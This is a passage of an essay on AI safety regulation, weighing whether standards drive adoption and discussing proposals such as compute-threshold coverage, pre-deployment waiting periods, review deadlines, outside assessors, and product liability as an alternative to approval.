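There is little evidence that AI needs safety standards to gain users. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that ChatGPT may have had the fastest-growing user base of any product in history, and it grew with hardly any rules in place. American companies have since adopted Chinese open-weight models despite security warnings. Hospitals and banks may be more careful than consumers and start-ups, but they also need different information. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon doesn't show whether it will summarise a hospital's patient records correctly.

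The case for clear rules is stronger. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight because officials acted on unpublished criteria. Businesses that depend on a model would rather know in advance what could end their access to it, whether or not the rules make them trust the model more.

### Making standards cheaper

Several designs could reduce these burdens, most obviously narrow coverage. Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models above a certain computing threshold and only to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests requiring a waiting period before internal use only if a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so minor updates would not be delayed.

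The wait in annawang's proposal has a fixed minimum length, which would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It begins when the developer files a digital fingerprint of an unfinished version of the model with an auditor, and the developer can keep training while it tests that version. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing harm. Because the minimum is fixed, the developer gains nothing by rushing its tests.

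A government review also needs a time limit. Experience with drug reviews suggests that a deadline works best if the regulator is also funded to hire enough staff. Published criteria would shorten reviews further, because developers could run the same tests during training and fix problems before the official review began. They would also make it harder for officials to favour one company over another, a bias that Amodei's proposal is specifically meant to prevent.

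To reduce paperwork, Brundage wants regulators to accept the safety documents that companies already publish and to presume that rules should get simpler over time. Outside assessors could join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and report their findings, which might suit small companies that can't spare anyone to interpret a long code.

Regulators also face developers who know more than they do and have little reason to be candid. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the rule that does best in the worst case, when the regulator can't tell how developers will learn about the risks. It arrives at a fairly simple rule that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard cap on experimentation. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try a product on a limited scale under supervision. The cap lets some people benefit early while limiting how much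 can go wrong.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval, so that companies pay for the harm their products cause. Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability does not delay releases, and it suits harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as a faulty product that loses its customers money. But no AI developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to replace testing for dangers that large.
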